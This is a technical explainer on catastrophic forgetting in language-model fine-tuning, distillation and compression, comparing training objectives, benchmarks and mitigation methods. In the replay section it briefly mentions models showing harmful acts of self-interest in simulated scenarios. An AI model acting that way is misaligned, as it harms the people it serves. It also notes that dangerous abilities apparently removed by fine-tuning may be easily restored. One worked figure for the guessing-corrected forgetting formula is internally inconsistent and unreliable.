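# Preserving general capabilities when a language model is fine-tuned or distilled

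## The two training targets and how capability loss is measured

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next token (a token is a word or part of one). To produce an answer, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. All of the model's abilities, such as arithmetic, translation and declining dangerous requests, are exercised through these next-token probabilities, which depend on billions of numerical weights.

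Developers usually change a model's weights after the first round of training. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller body of text to teach a task, a style or a set of facts. In its most common form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the text consists of questions with example answers. *Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, often to get similar behaviour from a smaller model. *Quantisation* stores the weights at lower numerical precision, and *pruning* removes weights that seem to contribute little. Both are meant to save memory and computing time. *Unlearning* trains a model to lose an ability, such as helping with weapons.

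Each of these changes can damage abilities it was not meant to affect. When training on something new causes the damage, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. For example, in *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on questions about recent biomedical articles. Its accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its accuracy on a test of instruction-following fell from 71% to 9%.

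In this section, the original model is the model before fine-tuning or distillation, and the modified model is the result. The modified model can be trained in two main ways. A *task-specific loss* scores it only on the labels or rewards of the chosen task. *Output matching* trains it to reproduce another model's next-token probabilities, usually the original model's when the aim is to preserve abilities. Many methods combine the two, so developers often have to choose how much of each to use and on what text.

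### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Suppose that after the words "Tomorrow will be", the original model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "sunny", 0.2 to "cloudy" and 0.1 to "cold", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Let p₀(v) be the original model's probability of token v at this point in the text, and let q(v) be the modified model's.

In supervised fine-tuning the example answer supplies the next token, y, and the loss at that position is the cross-entropy

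cross-entropy = −log q(y)

which training then averages over the tokens of the answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The loss reaches zero only when the model gives y a probability of 1. The other tokens matter only through their total: the loss is the same whether the remaining probability sits on a near-synonym or on gibberish. Nor, as Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, point out, does the fine-tuning objective contain any term for abilities unrelated to the task.

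Output matching puts a whole distribution in place of the single token. It usually minimises a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which has two directions:

forward KL(p₀ ‖ q) = Σ p₀(v) log [ p₀(v) / q(v) ]

reverse KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(v) log [ q(v) / p₀(v) ]

The sums run over the vocabulary. Neither quantity can be negative, and both are zero when the two distributions are identical. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on the foundations of distillation, gives this as the reason to prefer divergences to plain cross-entropy when one model learns from another.

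The two directions of KL penalise different mistakes. Suppose a modified model never outputs "cold" and splits that word's probability between "sunny" and "cloudy" in proportion to their original probabilities, giving roughly (0.78, 0.22, 0). Forward KL is infinite, because the original model still gives "cold" 0.1 and the formula divides by zero. Reverse KL is only log(10/9), about 0.105 nats. If the modified model instead puts probability on "purple", to which the original gives none, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL stays finite. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) repeats the usual shorthand that forward KL favours coverage and reverse KL favours concentration. This matters for preserving abilities because a behaviour that the original model shows rarely can vanish with only a small penalty under reverse KL.

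The difference shows up in trained models too. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied the direction of the KL and the source of the training text separately, and measured the student's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability). Forward KL raised the entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of text. Changing the source of the text had a third to half as much effect.

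Computing either sum in full takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary has more than a hundred thousand tokens. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) notes that practitioners therefore often approximate it with a few sampled tokens or only the most likely ones.

### The example worked through

The gradients that training follows are simplest to examine at the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A training step lowers a token's logit if the gradient there is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative. For cross-entropy, the gradient is q − e(y), where e(y) is 1 at the label and 0 everywhere else. For forward KL, it is q − p₀, as Shi and colleagues derive in their appendix.

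In this example, the label is "cloudy". The table gives the gradients at the original model and at a damaged model whose probabilities have shifted to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| | sunny | cloudy | cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy gradient at the original model | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Output-matching gradient at the original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged model's probabilities | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
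| Output-matching gradient at the damaged model | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Cross-entropy on the label "cloudy" strongly shifts the original model's probability away from "sunny", even though nothing is wrong with that model. If the same label keeps coming, the shift stops only when "cloudy" has probability 1, where the forward KL from the original model is infinite. Output matching leaves the original model unchanged. At the damaged model, the forward KL is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085 nats (the reverse KL is about 0.092), and output matching moves the model back toward the original by raising the probability of "sunny" and lowering the other two.

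The zero gradient also means that a model trained only to match its original outputs learns nothing. To teach a new task, output matching needs a teacher that differs from the original model, or an additional task-specific loss. The zero gradient also holds only for the texts in the training set. Shi and colleagues stress that matching constrains the model directly on those texts and affects its behaviour on other texts only through shared weights, so a small KL divergence bounds the change in behaviour only over the kind of text used to compute the average.

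### Who supplies the labels

Much of the apparent gulf between the two targets closes if the labels come from the original model itself. Draw the label at random from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and look at the damaged model again. With the label "sunny" the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with "cloudy" it is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), and with "cold" it is (0.5, 0.3, −0.8). Weight these by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and they add up to (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), exactly the output-matching gradient. In general

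Σ p₀(y) [ q − e(y) ] = q − p₀

because the weights sum to 1 and the average of e(y) is p₀. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, put the same fact in terms of the losses. Expected cross-entropy equals forward KL plus the entropy of the distribution that supplies the labels, and since that entropy does not depend on the model in training, minimising one minimises the other. In the example, 0.887 = 0.085 + 0.802.

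So cross-entropy does not in itself cause capability loss. The two targets differ in where the labels come from and in how much of the distribution each label conveys, which is little for a single sampled token. At the original model, the sampled gradients average to zero, but each one is nonzero, and their expected squared length is 0.46. Training on sampled tokens therefore moves the model around randomly, while matching the full distribution would leave it unchanged.

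Shi and colleagues tested both differences. They fine-tuned three models of three to four billion parameters on facts from two technical fields, and mixed answers to general instructions into every training step to limit forgetting. Without those answers, scores on five general benchmarks fell by 28.1 points on average. The drop was 2.4 points when the model was trained to match the original model's full distributions on the original's own answers, and 3.1 points when it was trained on only the tokens of those answers with cross-entropy. When the answers to the same prompts came from a public dataset instead, cross-entropy training led to a drop of 7.5 points. The source of the answers mattered a good deal more than the form of the loss. The sizes of these gaps may not carry over to other settings, because the models were small, training lasted only 300 steps, and the general instructions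 were similar in kind to the benchmarks.

*On-policy data* is text sampled from the current version of the model being trained. *Off-model data* is text written by people or a different model. The saved answers in Shi and colleagues' experiment fall between the two, because the model wrote them before training began and they go out of date as it changes. Ordinary SFT uses off-model data. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of that answer. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model, an earlier copy of it, or the same model with extra context such as a worked solution.

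*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) explains why people often conflate "on-policy" with "reverse KL". The divergence between two models' whole answers can be broken down token by token in only two ways, as forward KL on text from the teacher or as reverse KL on text from the student. A developer can still use either KL direction with either source of text, and the paper treats the direction and the source as independent choices.

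On-policy text has its own drawback, because the teacher must predict the next token after whatever the student has written. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave a teacher the correct solution to arithmetic-style problems and measured how often its most likely next token was correct. The rate was 80.4% when the preceding text followed the correct solution and 6.5% when it came from an untrained student.

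### Measuring what a model has lost

Researchers usually measure capability loss by running the same benchmarks on the original and modified models and calculating the difference in scores. Three common benchmarks are MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase. HumanEval sets programming problems and runs the answers against tests. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) uses all three in a larger suite of nine categories, two of them about safety (resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful prompts). Work on safety defences sometimes sets a looser standard. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) counts helpful behaviour as preserved if the defended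 model scores about the same as the undefended one on a reference task. KL divergence from the original model can also serve as a warning of forgetting, but benchmark scores are needed to identify which abilities were lost.

Whether a benchmark detects capability loss can depend on how it collects answers. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 44.9 points on IFEval but only 0.4 on MMLU. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, which required no writing from the model. IFEval required written responses, and their median length fell from 190 words to 20. Joshi and colleagues also found most of the loss in tests that require written output. Testing retention only with multiple-choice questions would have missed that models had largely stopped working as assistants.

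A retention score also means little without the score on the new task, since a model that learned nothing in training has usually kept its prior abilities. A fair comparison therefore uses models that perform roughly equally on the new task. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, at two settings of the learning rate and batch size. The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task and kept 9.27 points more of the prior abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the gap on the new task was about one question, but a developer who tuned for that task alone would have picked the less gentle setting.

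When methods differ in how much they gain, researchers plot learning against forgetting and look for the *Pareto frontier*, the methods that no other method beats on one axis without losing on the other. Shi and colleagues' replay method beat or equalled its rivals on both axes in 35 of 42 comparisons. In the other seven, the rival learned up to 3.1 points more but forgot at least 2.33 points more, and the plot alone can't show which is preferable. Joshi and colleagues instead add gain and retention into a single score. Another option is to set a limit on forgetting and see which method learns most within it, though the result can depend on the limit. On questions from the American bar exam, SFT gained 7.3 points whether two or three points of forgetting were allowed, while an on-policy form of self-distillation gained 8.6 points with two allowed and 18.5 with three.

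### What an average hides

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and tested each resulting model on nine benchmarks outside its task. They counted a change only if it exceeded three points, about three times the noise they measured between runs. Of the 126 comparisons, 55 improved, 41 held steady and 30 got worse, and 13 of the 14 fine-tuned models got worse on at least one benchmark. The worst case was a Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on medical questions, whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. That drop lowers the mean over the nine benchmarks by only about ten points, and improvements on other benchmarks can offset part of it.

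The measured loss therefore depends on how the changes are averaged. Joshi and colleagues average all changes, so a gain of 20 points on one benchmark cancels a loss of 20 on another. Shi and colleagues count each gain as zero before averaging, so the same pair gives 10 points of forgetting. They also report the largest single fall. Their method is better for measuring whether capabilities are preserved, because a gain on one benchmark doesn't restore a lost ability to the people who relied on it.

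The same cancelling happens inside a single benchmark. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by 6.5 points after fine-tuning, from 46.2% to 39.7%. But 9.1% of the problems had flipped from right to wrong, and newly solved ones covered the difference. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, make such flips the definition of forgetting, on the ground that recalling one president does not make up for losing another. On multiple-choice tests some flips are only luck. Two models that guess at random between two options will show a quarter of the items going from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues accordingly subtract the flips that guessing would produce,

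[ (1 − a) / (k − 1) ] × (1 − b)

where a and b are the accuracies before and after, and k is the number of options. If accuracy on a four-option test drops from 80% to 70%, this comes to two points. (Their own text puts the corrected forgetting in that case at about 6%, from a raw 10%; the formula gives 8%.)

Testing the parts of an ability separately shows more precisely what was lost. *CapTrack* (2026), an evaluation suite for forgetting, does this, and in one breakdown the damage to tool use was mostly in multi-turn tasks, while single-turn tasks held up fairly well. Some abilities are too specific for any standard suite, because nobody would think to test for them without knowing what the model was for. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned for nutrition questions. Its rate of acknowledging that a query was not about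 food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%.

A model may score lower even though its weights still hold the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues warn that this may explain even their corrected figure, since the model might do better with a different prompt. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, Shi and colleagues found that the share of responses from which their program could extract no answer rose from 6% to 45% after plain fine-tuning.

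## How training on a task-specific loss erodes other capabilities

### Why a narrow dataset changes behaviour elsewhere

A language model doesn't keep a separate set of weights for each ability. Many of the weights it uses to answer a medical question also serve when it writes code or keeps a reply short, so a training step aimed at one ability moves the others too. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and h the gradient of the loss on some other kind of text. A step with learning rate η, the number that sets how far each step moves the weights, changes the weights by −ηg. To a first approximation, it changes the loss on the other text by

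−η (g · h)

The other ability improves along with the task when g and h point in similar directions, and gets worse when they point in opposing directions. Both happen in practice. In Abro and Tahir's tests, more of the unrelated benchmark scores rose than fell.

A developer who cared about both kinds of text would minimise both losses together. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) gives the ideal objective as

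average loss on the task data + average loss on general data

SFT keeps only the first term, so nothing in training counteracts a step for which g · h is negative. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have the general data it was trained on, and even when they do, the two terms can conflict.

Labels that the model would rarely produce add to the problem. The cross-entropy gradient q − e(y) has a magnitude of 0.1 on the label's logit when the model already gives the label a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 when it gives the label a probability of 0.01. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports these probabilities for six models on a dataset of worked medical calculations. Most tokens were easy, with median probabilities near 1. The few hard ones included facts that the models needed to learn, such as a conversion factor for opioid doses,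 but some were hard only because the dataset's style differed from the model's own. Cross-entropy trains the model on both in the same way, although the developer wants it to learn only the facts.

### Measured losses and SFT-as-context

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) compares 19 fine-tuned models with their original versions. Sixteen are popular downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, half for mathematics and half for programming. The researchers trained the other three to estimate a meal's nutritional content from a description. On tests of general capabilities, the fine-tuned models scored an average of 33.2 percentage points lower than the originals.

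That figure is the unweighted mean of eleven results, two of which are falls of about 76 points each from the nutrition models. Without those two, the mean fall is 23.7 points. Several of the tests also check the form of an answer more than its content, such as whether a program contains exactly three comment lines. The researchers took the sixteen downloads as they found them, so the figure can't show how much of the loss gentler training would have avoided.

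Their remedy, SFT-as-context, uses both the fine-tuned model and the original without changing any weights. The fine-tuned model answers the query. The original model then receives the query, that answer, and a fixed instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. It writes the reply the user sees. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the models for each domain.

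| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), % | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench), % | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Nutrition estimates, average error (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Multilingual school mathematics, mathematics models, % | 90.6 | 50.2 | 87.5 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval), coding models, % | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
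| Questions in a conversation, coding models, % | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replying in the query's language, nutrition models, % | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognising that a query is not about food, nutrition models, % | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

On average, the combination kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the loss that fine-tuning had caused in general capabilities. It can also do things that neither model can do alone, such as accurately estimating a meal's nutrition while replying in Spanish or another language that the fine-tuning data did not include.

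A second pass with the same instruction doesn't explain the gains. The original model's nutrition error stayed at 36.6 when it received its own first answer as context, and the fine-tuned model replied in the right language only 1.3% of the time when it received its own. The weakest results came from mathematics problems with formatting rules, where 7-billion-parameter original models often copied the boxed answer and ignored the rules. These models ended 7.5 points below their unaided score on average, compared with 1.8 points below for 32-billion-parameter models.

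The researchers also derive a bound for queries outside the fine-tuned domain. They assume that the original model infers which domain a query belongs to and answers accordingly. If reading the fine-tuned model's answer lowers the probability of any domain by at most a fraction ρ, the KL divergence from ideal answers rises by at most −log(1 − ρ), which is 0.105 nats for ρ = 0.1. The bound is useful only when ρ is small, which the theorem assumes without proof. One pair of models provides some indirect support for this assumption. The original model gave 37% of its attention to the fine-tuned answer on nutrition queries and 15% on queries unrelated to food.

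SFT-as-context requires generating two answers per query, and it doesn't restore the general capabilities that the model lost in fine-tuning. A developer who needs a single model with both task-specific and general capabilities still has to address that loss.

### Off-model data and unfamiliar reasoning

In 2026 a group of researchers tested several explanations for the damage that off-model data does. They trained student models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat requests, and then gave them 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval. Some did much worse on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on a set of olympiad problems, and their scores fell more on harder questions. The training data contained only a few simple mathematics problems, and removing them made no difference.

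Qwen models lost ability even after training on answers from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A regression over the teacher-student pairs also predicted a substantial loss of ability where teacher and student were equally able, so copying weaker teachers doesn't seem to fully explain the decline.

The researchers next considered whether surprising text might cause large changes to the weights. The improbability of the teacher's text under the student model correlated only weakly with the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were more improbable than its chat answers but did much less harm. Such lists are full of tokens the student could not have predicted, so the damage seems to depend on what the student learns from rare labels as well as how rare they are.

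Another possibility was that SFT in effect adds noise to the weights, which would damage the model whatever the prompt. To test this, the researchers trained a student on a mix of examples. Half had the label "mode A" in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and used the student's own answers, while the other half had the label "mode B" and used the teacher's. Afterwards, the student solved mathematics problems about as well as before with "mode A" in the prompt, but did worse with "mode B". The ability was therefore still in the weights, which were the same in both cases.

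The researchers favour the explanation that off-model SFT makes the student reason in an unfamiliar style. Qwen models normally lay out their working with headings and mathematical notation. After training on answers from a small Llama model, they stopped doing so, and they had never learned to solve hard problems in the new style. The strongest evidence is that a small amount of training on chat answers the student had written before off-model SFT usually restored its original performance. Those answers were unrelated to the benchmarks, so they could hardly have retaught the mathematics. Starting the student's solution with a few words from the original model also helped, and much more than the same words helped a Llama model.

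Two other experiments fit the same explanation. Some Qwen models can reason in a hidden draft before answering. When the researchers trained only the models' final answers on text they hadn't written, then turned the drafts back on for the test, the models lost less capability. In the other experiment, each student model wrote answers while playing a pirate, and the researchers then trained it on those answers without the pirate instruction. The text was unusual, but the student had written it, and training on it did little damage outside IFEval, which directly penalises such changes of style.

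De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found a similar result in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They wanted to teach Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals, starting with answers by GPT-4.1. Either GPT-4.1 or the student then rewrote those answers to bring out the reasons behind them. Training on the student's rewrites preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than training on GPT-4.1's, but taught the concern for animals less strongly. Training on rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA accuracy, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved it about as well as the student's own. How closely a teacher's writing resembles the student's therefore seems to matter more than the teacher's ability.

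### Erased or merely unused

If a few generic examples bring back an ability, training did not erase it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from small, controlled models. Fine-tuning changed their existing capabilities very little, and when a capability seemed lost, a little more training on the original data restored it. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* also starts from the possibility that such fine-tuning suppresses capabilities without removing them.

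Most of the loss in these experiments was suppression, but some of it may have been real damage. When the researchers let the degraded Qwen model attempt each olympiad problem up to 64 times, the gap between it and the original narrowed but did not close. Reinforcement learning restored the lost performance only in some cases. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, and so might cause only shallow damage. When the researchers trained all the weights, the Qwen students still recovered, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not recover fully and got worse in both modes.

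A user can't tell whether an ability has been suppressed or erased until someone carries out the recovery training. The difference matters to developers because suppressed abilities take little training to restore. It also matters for safety, because a dangerous ability that fine-tuning seems to have removed may be just as easy to restore.

### Smaller learning rates

Several studies argue that much of the reported damage comes from aggressive training rather than from SFT itself. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models of three to four billion parameters on MedCalc, a clinical calculation task, and kept the checkpoint that did best on it, as a practitioner would. Lowering the learning rate from 5×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ reduced the models' average MedCalc score from 55.8% to 53.4% but raised their average on three general benchmarks from 38.1% to 69.2%. Many earlier studies that reported severe forgetting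 had used learning rates of 5×10⁻⁶ or 2×10⁻⁵.

Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss. Suppose that training improves the model's fit to the task data by Δ, through updates that each change its output distribution by a step of size λ, between 0 and 1. Then, under their assumptions, the fit to general text worsens by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A smaller learning rate makes λ smaller and so shrinks the second term. It does nothing to the first, so the theorem allows some forgetting at any learning rate, and being only an upper limit it doesn't say how much will occur.

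A companion result is that the largest safe step is proportional to ε/√s, where ε is how much forgetting the developer will tolerate and s is the average number of hard tokens in a training example. The safe step doubles when examples have a quarter as many hard tokens. This fits the results on ESCI, a dataset for matching shopping queries with products, where a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 10⁻⁶ when the training answers contained a label without reasoning.

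Joshi and colleagues extended the argument to comparisons between SFT and methods that train on the model's own outputs. Other researchers had found severe forgetting when they used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. Joshi and colleagues used different settings and found that SFT gained more on MMLU than before, matched a reinforcement-learning method on it, and lost essentially nothing on other tests. They also trained the model on chemistry and then on tool use. Aggressive settings for the second task produced a good tool-use score, but the model lost much of its chemistry ability. Gentler settings preserved both.

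On chemistry, choosing settings by the new task alone gave supervised fine-tuning 2.2 points more gain but 7.1 points more forgetting than choosing by both gain and retention. Checking retention need not take much compute. Three test categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choices as all nine. On two of the three tasks, a simple search found settings as good as the best after four training runs instead of 21. On the third, the bar exam, it fell 2.72 points short on the combined score.

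The bar exam is also where the argument from learning rates is weakest. The best settings for SFT still lowered general capability by 9.9 points while raising bar exam performance by 23.3, and self-distillation did better on both measures. More training does not always make up for a low learning rate, either. A third pass through the data helped slightly but did not match the results of two passes at higher rates.

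The trade-off is larger when a model learns a language. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on Galician. After ordinary SFT, the model won 89.0% of head-to-head comparisons with the original, adjusted for ties, but its average score on four general benchmarks fell by 14.3 points. A small learning rate reduced that drop to 0.7 points, but the win rate fell to 77.5%. On a second model, the same change lowered the win rate by only three points. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the learning rate affects both which abilities a model loses and how much it loses, in patterns that vary by model and task. Its sweeps don't establish a learning rate that is safe in every case.

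A lower learning rate is therefore the first thing to try, and a study that compares a new method with SFT at a single high rate provides little evidence about SFT in general. A lower rate does not guarantee that the model keeps its other capabilities, and how much it reduces learning of the new task depends on the task.

### Token reweighting, LoRA and model averaging

For cases where a low learning rate is not enough, Lin and colleagues propose Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which reduces the influence of hard tokens. Let ℓᵢ = −log pᵢ be the loss on token i. TALR looks for weights wᵢ that sum to 1 and minimise

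Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ + τ Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

The first sum favours easy tokens. On its own it would put all the weight on the easiest one, and the second sum prevents this by rewarding an even spread. The solution is proportional to

wᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ)

and the training procedure uses this expression directly as the weight on each token's loss. It recomputes the weights at every step and applies a minimum so that no token drops out entirely.

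With τ = 1, the weight equals the probability. For the two labels from before, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, plain cross-entropy gives logit gradients of size 0.1 and 0.99, so the less likely label's gradient is about ten times as large as the more likely one's. Under TALR the sizes are 0.09 and 0.0099, so the less likely label's gradient is only about a ninth as large. As training makes a hard token more probable, its weight rises, so the model learns difficult material gradually. In practice, τ follows the median loss in each batch and falls as the model learns.

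TALR relies on probability alone, so it can't distinguish a fact the model doesn't know from phrasing the model wouldn't use. It gives both less weight, which may be why models trained with it tend to learn somewhat less.

Lin and colleagues compared TALR with four older methods. An *L2 penalty* adds a term to the loss that grows as the weights move away from their original values. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) leaves each weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Model averaging* takes a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights after training. *FLOW* gives whole examples more influence on training if the original model already handles them well. The table shows average MedCalc scores for three models, in per cent.

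| Method | Task, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | Task, rate 5×10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5×10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Model averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

Changing the learning rate had a larger effect than any of the special methods. At the higher rate, TALR retained 12 points more than plain SFT on the general benchmarks and lost less than two points on the task. Plain SFT at the lower rate scored 19 points higher on the general benchmarks than TALR at the higher rate, and 0.8 points lower on the task.

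The LoRA row looks worse than it should because one of the three models, Gemma3-4B, scored only 12.4% on the general benchmarks with LoRA at either learning rate, which pulls the average down. At the higher rate, the two Qwen models kept about 66% with LoRA, against 44% with plain SFT, but they learned much less of the task with LoRA. Practitioners usually run LoRA at higher learning rates than these, and at such rates the models might have learned more and also forgotten more.

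In the Galician experiment, LoRA won 90.5% of comparisons but lost 13.4 points of general capability, almost as much as plain SFT. Its IFEval score fell by 45.6 points. Model averaging and the L2 penalty lost more general capability than plain SFT did. TALR lost only 0.9 points, with the same win rate as a small learning rate. So on the medical task, LoRA and model averaging preserved more capability mainly where they also learned less, and neither offers dependable protection.

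### Forgetting in widely used pipelines

Most studies of forgetting train a model on one narrow dataset, or on several in sequence, but companies usually train on broad mixtures in several stages. To measure forgetting in practice, Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 released models with the checkpoints they came from, on about a hundred sub-benchmarks. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterward, corrected for guessing. They call forgetting low if it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate up to 20%, and high beyond that.

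Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far below what was expected from the continual-learning literature. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, caused somewhat more loss on questions about culture and general knowledge but clear gains in mathematics. Training raw models on long reasoning produced similar forgetting and larger gains. Fine-tuning an existing assistant on a small set of reasoning examples produced little loss or gain. Larger models generally forgot less.

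Narrow data was the main exception. The OpenCodeReasoner models, which Nvidia trained on programming solutions, showed consistently high forgetting and few gains elsewhere, whereas the OpenThinker models, trained on a wider mix, did better. A coding model of the same family also had one of the largest drops in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, losing 73.4 points on questions in a conversation. That paper's average drop of 33.2 points comes entirely from models specialised in a single domain, which makes the two studies easier to reconcile.

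Many of Harmon and colleagues' cases again look like suppression. Some of the coding models put their answers inside a program, or answered a multiple-choice question with a number when the test required a letter. The team used another language model to judge the answers to account for these differences in format.

Their results are only partly reassuring. Even moderate forgetting means that a model now fails perhaps one in seven of the questions it used to answer correctly. They also group SFT with reinforcement learning, because the two showed similar patterns in their data, so the results can't isolate the effect of a task-specific loss on written answers. They compared finished products, whose developers had presumably tuned the settings and discarded runs that went badly. Mixing a specialised model's weights with those of its original did not reliably help, and in two of their three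 cases even a small share of the original weights made the specialised model worse.

### Weight penalties and replay

Two older ideas from continual learning try to supply the term for other abilities that SFT leaves out. Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, puts a price on changing the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It minimises

task loss + (c/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the original value of weight i, c sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ (the Fisher information) measures how strongly the model's outputs on earlier text respond to that weight. For small changes, ½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)² approximates the KL divergence between the original and modified outputs on that text, apart from interactions between weights. The method is therefore an indirect form of output matching that measures the change in outputs through the weights.

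An ordinary L2 penalty omits the Fᵢ and penalizes changes to every weight equally, which may explain its poor results. Joshi and colleagues found that the distance the weights had moved did not distinguish runs with catastrophic forgetting from harmless ones, so penalizing that distance gives little control over forgetting. The comparisons on MedCalc and Galician did not include elastic weight consolidation, so they don't show that it fails too. But computing Fᵢ requires text that represents the abilities to be kept, and a developer who has such text can train on it directly.

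Replay, which trains the model directly on examples of what it could already do, has held up better. Earlier versions mixed stored examples of old tasks into the new training data, which is hard when a company keeps its original data private. Current versions instead use the original model's answers to general instructions, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on a Qwen3-32B model that learned, from text written by Claude Opus, to reason from a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to make the model less inclined to harmful acts of self-interest in simulated scenarios. It lowered GPQA accuracy, but mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated instructions recovered most of the loss while the harmful acts stayed rare.

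When Claude Sonnet answered the same instructions instead, GPQA accuracy did not recover, so extra general examples were not enough by themselves. When the replay came only after the other training had finished, accuracy returned but the new behaviour faded. Mixing the replay into that training from the start preserved both accuracy and the new behaviour.

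## Matching the original model's outputs after quantisation or pruning

After quantisation or pruning, a model can be trained to match the original model's outputs, or trained with a task-specific loss on example answers like those the original learned from. Compression is the clearest setting for comparing these two targets because the compressed model has nothing new to learn. The original model is the obvious teacher, and the goal is to reach its benchmark scores.

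### How quantization-aware distillation works

Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*. They converted several of the company's models from 16-bit numbers to NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Each 4-bit number in NVFP4 can take only 15 distinct values, from −6 to 6, so each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that fits these values to the block. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the scale is 0.12/6 = 0.02, ignoring the rounding of the scale itself. Dividing a weight of 0.055 by this scale gives 2.75, which rounds to 3 and converts back to 0.06. A weight of 0.004 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero.

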